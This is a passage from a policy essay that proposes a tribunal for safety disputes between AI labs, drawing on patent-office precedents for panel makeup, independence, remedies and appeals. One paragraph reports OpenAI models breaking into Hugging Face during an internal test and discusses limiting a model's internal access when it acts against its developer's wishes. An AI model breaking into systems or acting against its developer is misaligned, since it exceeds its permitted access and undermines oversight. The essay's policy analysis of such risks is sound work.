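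A contract is the quickest way to set up the tribunal, because it needs only two labs and no legislation. But it wouldn't bind labs that don't sign it, so a legislature should eventually require the largest developers to join the tribunal, as American brokers have to join FINRA.

### Who should sit on the panel?

The law requires patent judges to have legal knowledge and scientific ability, and at least three of them hear each case. An AI panel would need a wider range of skills than one person is likely to have. For Lab A's complaint, the three members could be an experienced judge or arbitrator, a specialist in testing models, and someone who knows the harm in question, such as a biologist or a security engineer.

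Independent specialists are scarce. According to 李, people discussed as scientific advisers to the planned authority included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Both know the subject well, but Christiano could not credibly judge a case about OpenAI, and METR's staff work inside Anthropic. Embedded evaluators would be better as expert witnesses than as judges. Judges should hold no shares in any AI developer and should not work for one in the two years before or after their service.

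In many arbitrations each side picks one judge, and those two pick the third. Because there are only a handful of labs, a judge who wanted to be picked again would have a reason to please them. The tribunal should instead draw its judges by lot from a standing list, and an outside committee rather than the labs should choose who is on the list.

In *Ethicon v. Covidien* (2016), the Federal Circuit allowed the same patent judges to open a trial and then decide it, over Judge Pauline Newman's dissent. The patent office has since separated the two jobs. A tribunal that also separated them, and had different judges hear appeals, would need nine judges in all, which an industry this rich can afford.

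At least the screening and trial judges should work full time. In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) blame part-time members for some of the slowness of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. Darmon and Reed also fault it for ruling so narrowly that each decision affected few other posts. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice, so their criticism that the board can only make recommendations is too broad.

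Darmon and Reed propose a court of five to seven full-time staff inside each lab to interpret the document that describes how the lab's model should behave. They want it inside because the judges need technical knowledge and because only the lab can retrain the model. Neither reason would justify an internal court for a dispute between competitors, since Lab A would not trust judges employed by Lab B. Their point about precedent does apply, so a ruling on what Lab B's 2% limit covers should guide later cases about similar promises by other labs.

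### Political control of the judges

The patent office's judges have never been fully independent of its leaders. In a 2015 dispute, the office added judges to a panel that had already ruled, and the larger panel reached the opposite result. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed the judges in 2022, three quarters said that oversight by directors and managers had affected their independence.

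In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court in a sense made political control a constitutional requirement. Arthrex, a medical device company, had lost a surgical patent at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). It argued that judges appointed by the commerce secretary should not have the final say for the executive branch. Five of the nine justices agreed, because the Constitution reserves that kind of power for officials whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Court left the judges in place, without added protection, and let the Patent Office's Director, who is such an official, review and overturn their decisions.

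Under the same rule, either the Senate would have to confirm a federal AI tribunal's most senior judges, or a political appointee would need the power to overturn their rulings. Senate confirmation is slower but much better for a tribunal whose rulings could move share prices and affect competition with China. If an appointee does get the power to overturn rulings, the law should require written reasons and a deadline.

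Recent events at CAISSI show why independence matters. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. That would limit political influence but leave the question of who pays. If labs paid a fixed annual levy before anyone knew which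 of them would be in a dispute, a lab at least couldn't cut the tribunal's budget after losing a case.

### What the tribunal could order

The PTAB has little choice of remedy because it either upholds or cancels a patent claim. An AI tribunal would need milder options, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Order | What Lab B would have to do | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected statement | Replace the false claim and tell existing customers | The model is dangerous whatever people know about it |
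| Retest | Pay for a new neutral test by a set date and publish the result | The evidence of danger is already good |
| Added safeguard | Bring the failure rate below a stated limit | The safeguard is easy to get around, or blocks too much harmless use |
| Restricted access | Offer the disputed ability only to vetted customers | Criminals can pass the vetting, or the customers' own accounts are insecure |
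| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model, including through other companies | The danger comes from use inside Lab B |

The tribunal should match its order to the strength of the evidence. It should also specify the result Lab B must achieve and let Lab B's engineers choose the method. If the judges ordered a particular filter and attackers got past it, Lab B could truthfully say that it had complied.

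One order can also contain several steps. If Lab A won, the tribunal might give Lab B 14 days to get its failure rate below 2% on the tester's new prompts. If Lab B failed, it would have to limit the disputed ability to vetted customers, then withdraw it after another 30 days. Lab B would know the consequences of delay from the start, and the judges would not need to hold a second hearing. They should still be able to stop the later steps if the remaining failures turned out to be trivial.

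The last row of the table matters more than it used to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and taking a product off sale would not have prevented that. If the alleged danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, the tribunal may have to restrict what the model can access when used inside the company, such as the open internet or the code that trains its successor. A rival would seldom have the evidence for such an order, and a visiting tester would struggle to check that the company was obeying it. A government with powers of inspection probably has its greatest advantage over a private tribunal in these cases.

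### Models whose weights are already public

Most of these orders have little effect once a lab has published a model's weights. Users can remove an added safeguard by training the model a little further, and vetting new customers doesn't affect people who already have a copy. The developer can stop offering downloads and ask hosting sites to do the same, but copies will keep circulating.

The formula p > R / (R + C) reflects this. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of danger was enough to justify delaying publication, at a cost of $20 million, because the delay could prevent $900 million of harm. Suppose that after publication, removing the official downloads would also cost $20 million but prevent only $10 million of harm. The threshold would rise to 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, because the tribunal could prevent much less harm, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

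The tribunal could still order the developer to warn companies that have built products on the model, publish a safer version, and pay for defences against the specific danger. If the model is good at finding flaws in a common kind of software, for instance, the people who maintain that software should get the tester's findings before the public does. The tribunal could also require a neutral test before the same developer publishes the weights of a more capable model. That is likely to be the most valuable order, because it comes while harm can still be prevented.

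Criminals can also use a public ruling against a published model to choose which one to download. The tribunal should delay naming the dangerous ability until defenders have had time to prepare, unless attackers are clearly using it already.

### Who could overturn a ruling?

Patent law makes the decision to open a trial "final and nonappealable". In *Cuozzo*, the PTAB had opened a trial on two claims of a speedometer patent, using an argument that the petition had spelled out only for a third claim. The Supreme Court held that the owner could not appeal on that ground, but it left open the possibility of appeal when the office violates the Constitution or goes far beyond its powers. In *Thryv v. Click-to-Call* (2020), the Court held by seven votes to two that an owner also could not appeal on the ground that the petitioner had missed the one-year deadline. The PTAB had already found the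 claims unpatentable, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that throwing out its decision would waste that work and leave bad patent claims in force.

Her reasoning is even stronger for AI. If a tribunal has found after a full hearing that a model helps people make pathogens, nobody should reverse the finding just because Lab A's original filing was incomplete. But this reasoning applies only to decisions to hear a case. When a tribunal refuses a case, there is no work for an appeal to waste, and a dangerous model may stay on sale without anyone examining it. Lab A should therefore be able to appeal a refusal to different judges, who could decide within a week from the written file. Lab B should have to wait for the final ruling before objecting to the decision to hear the case.

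Appeals to ordinary courts could favour respondents. In *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (2014), the Federal Circuit refused to hear an appeal from a nonprofit that had unsuccessfully challenged a stem cell patent at the patent office. Anyone could ask the office for a review, but only someone with a concrete injury could appeal the result in court, and the patent had not injured the nonprofit. A lab that lost its challenge to a rival's model in a federal tribunal could be barred from appealing for the same reason, while a lab ordered to withdraw its product would always have an injury. If only respondents could appeal, the courts would correct rulings that were too strict but not those that were too lenient. The challenger could argue that it was losing sales to an unsafe competitor, but judges might not accept this.

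Courts review private arbitration even more narrowly. American judges can set aside an award on grounds such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding the agreed powers, but generally not because the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot widen this review by contract. Labs that chose arbitration would therefore have to build an appeal into the arbitration process itself.

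Three new judges could hear such appeals within three weeks. They should accept the neutral tester's measurements unless there was a clear error, but decide for themselves what a lab's promise means and whether the order is too harsh. Orders against serious dangers should stay in force during the appeal. Corrections to a lab's public statements can wait until the appeal is decided, since a lab that publicly admits a falsehood and then wins will struggle to repair the damage. If a lab wins an appeal against a restriction, a fund that all members pay into could cover part of its losses, so the challenger would not have to.

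No private ruling should bind a government. If the tribunal clears Lab B's model, California or the European Commission should still be free to act on the same evidence, and the contract should not stop Lab A from sending them that evidence.
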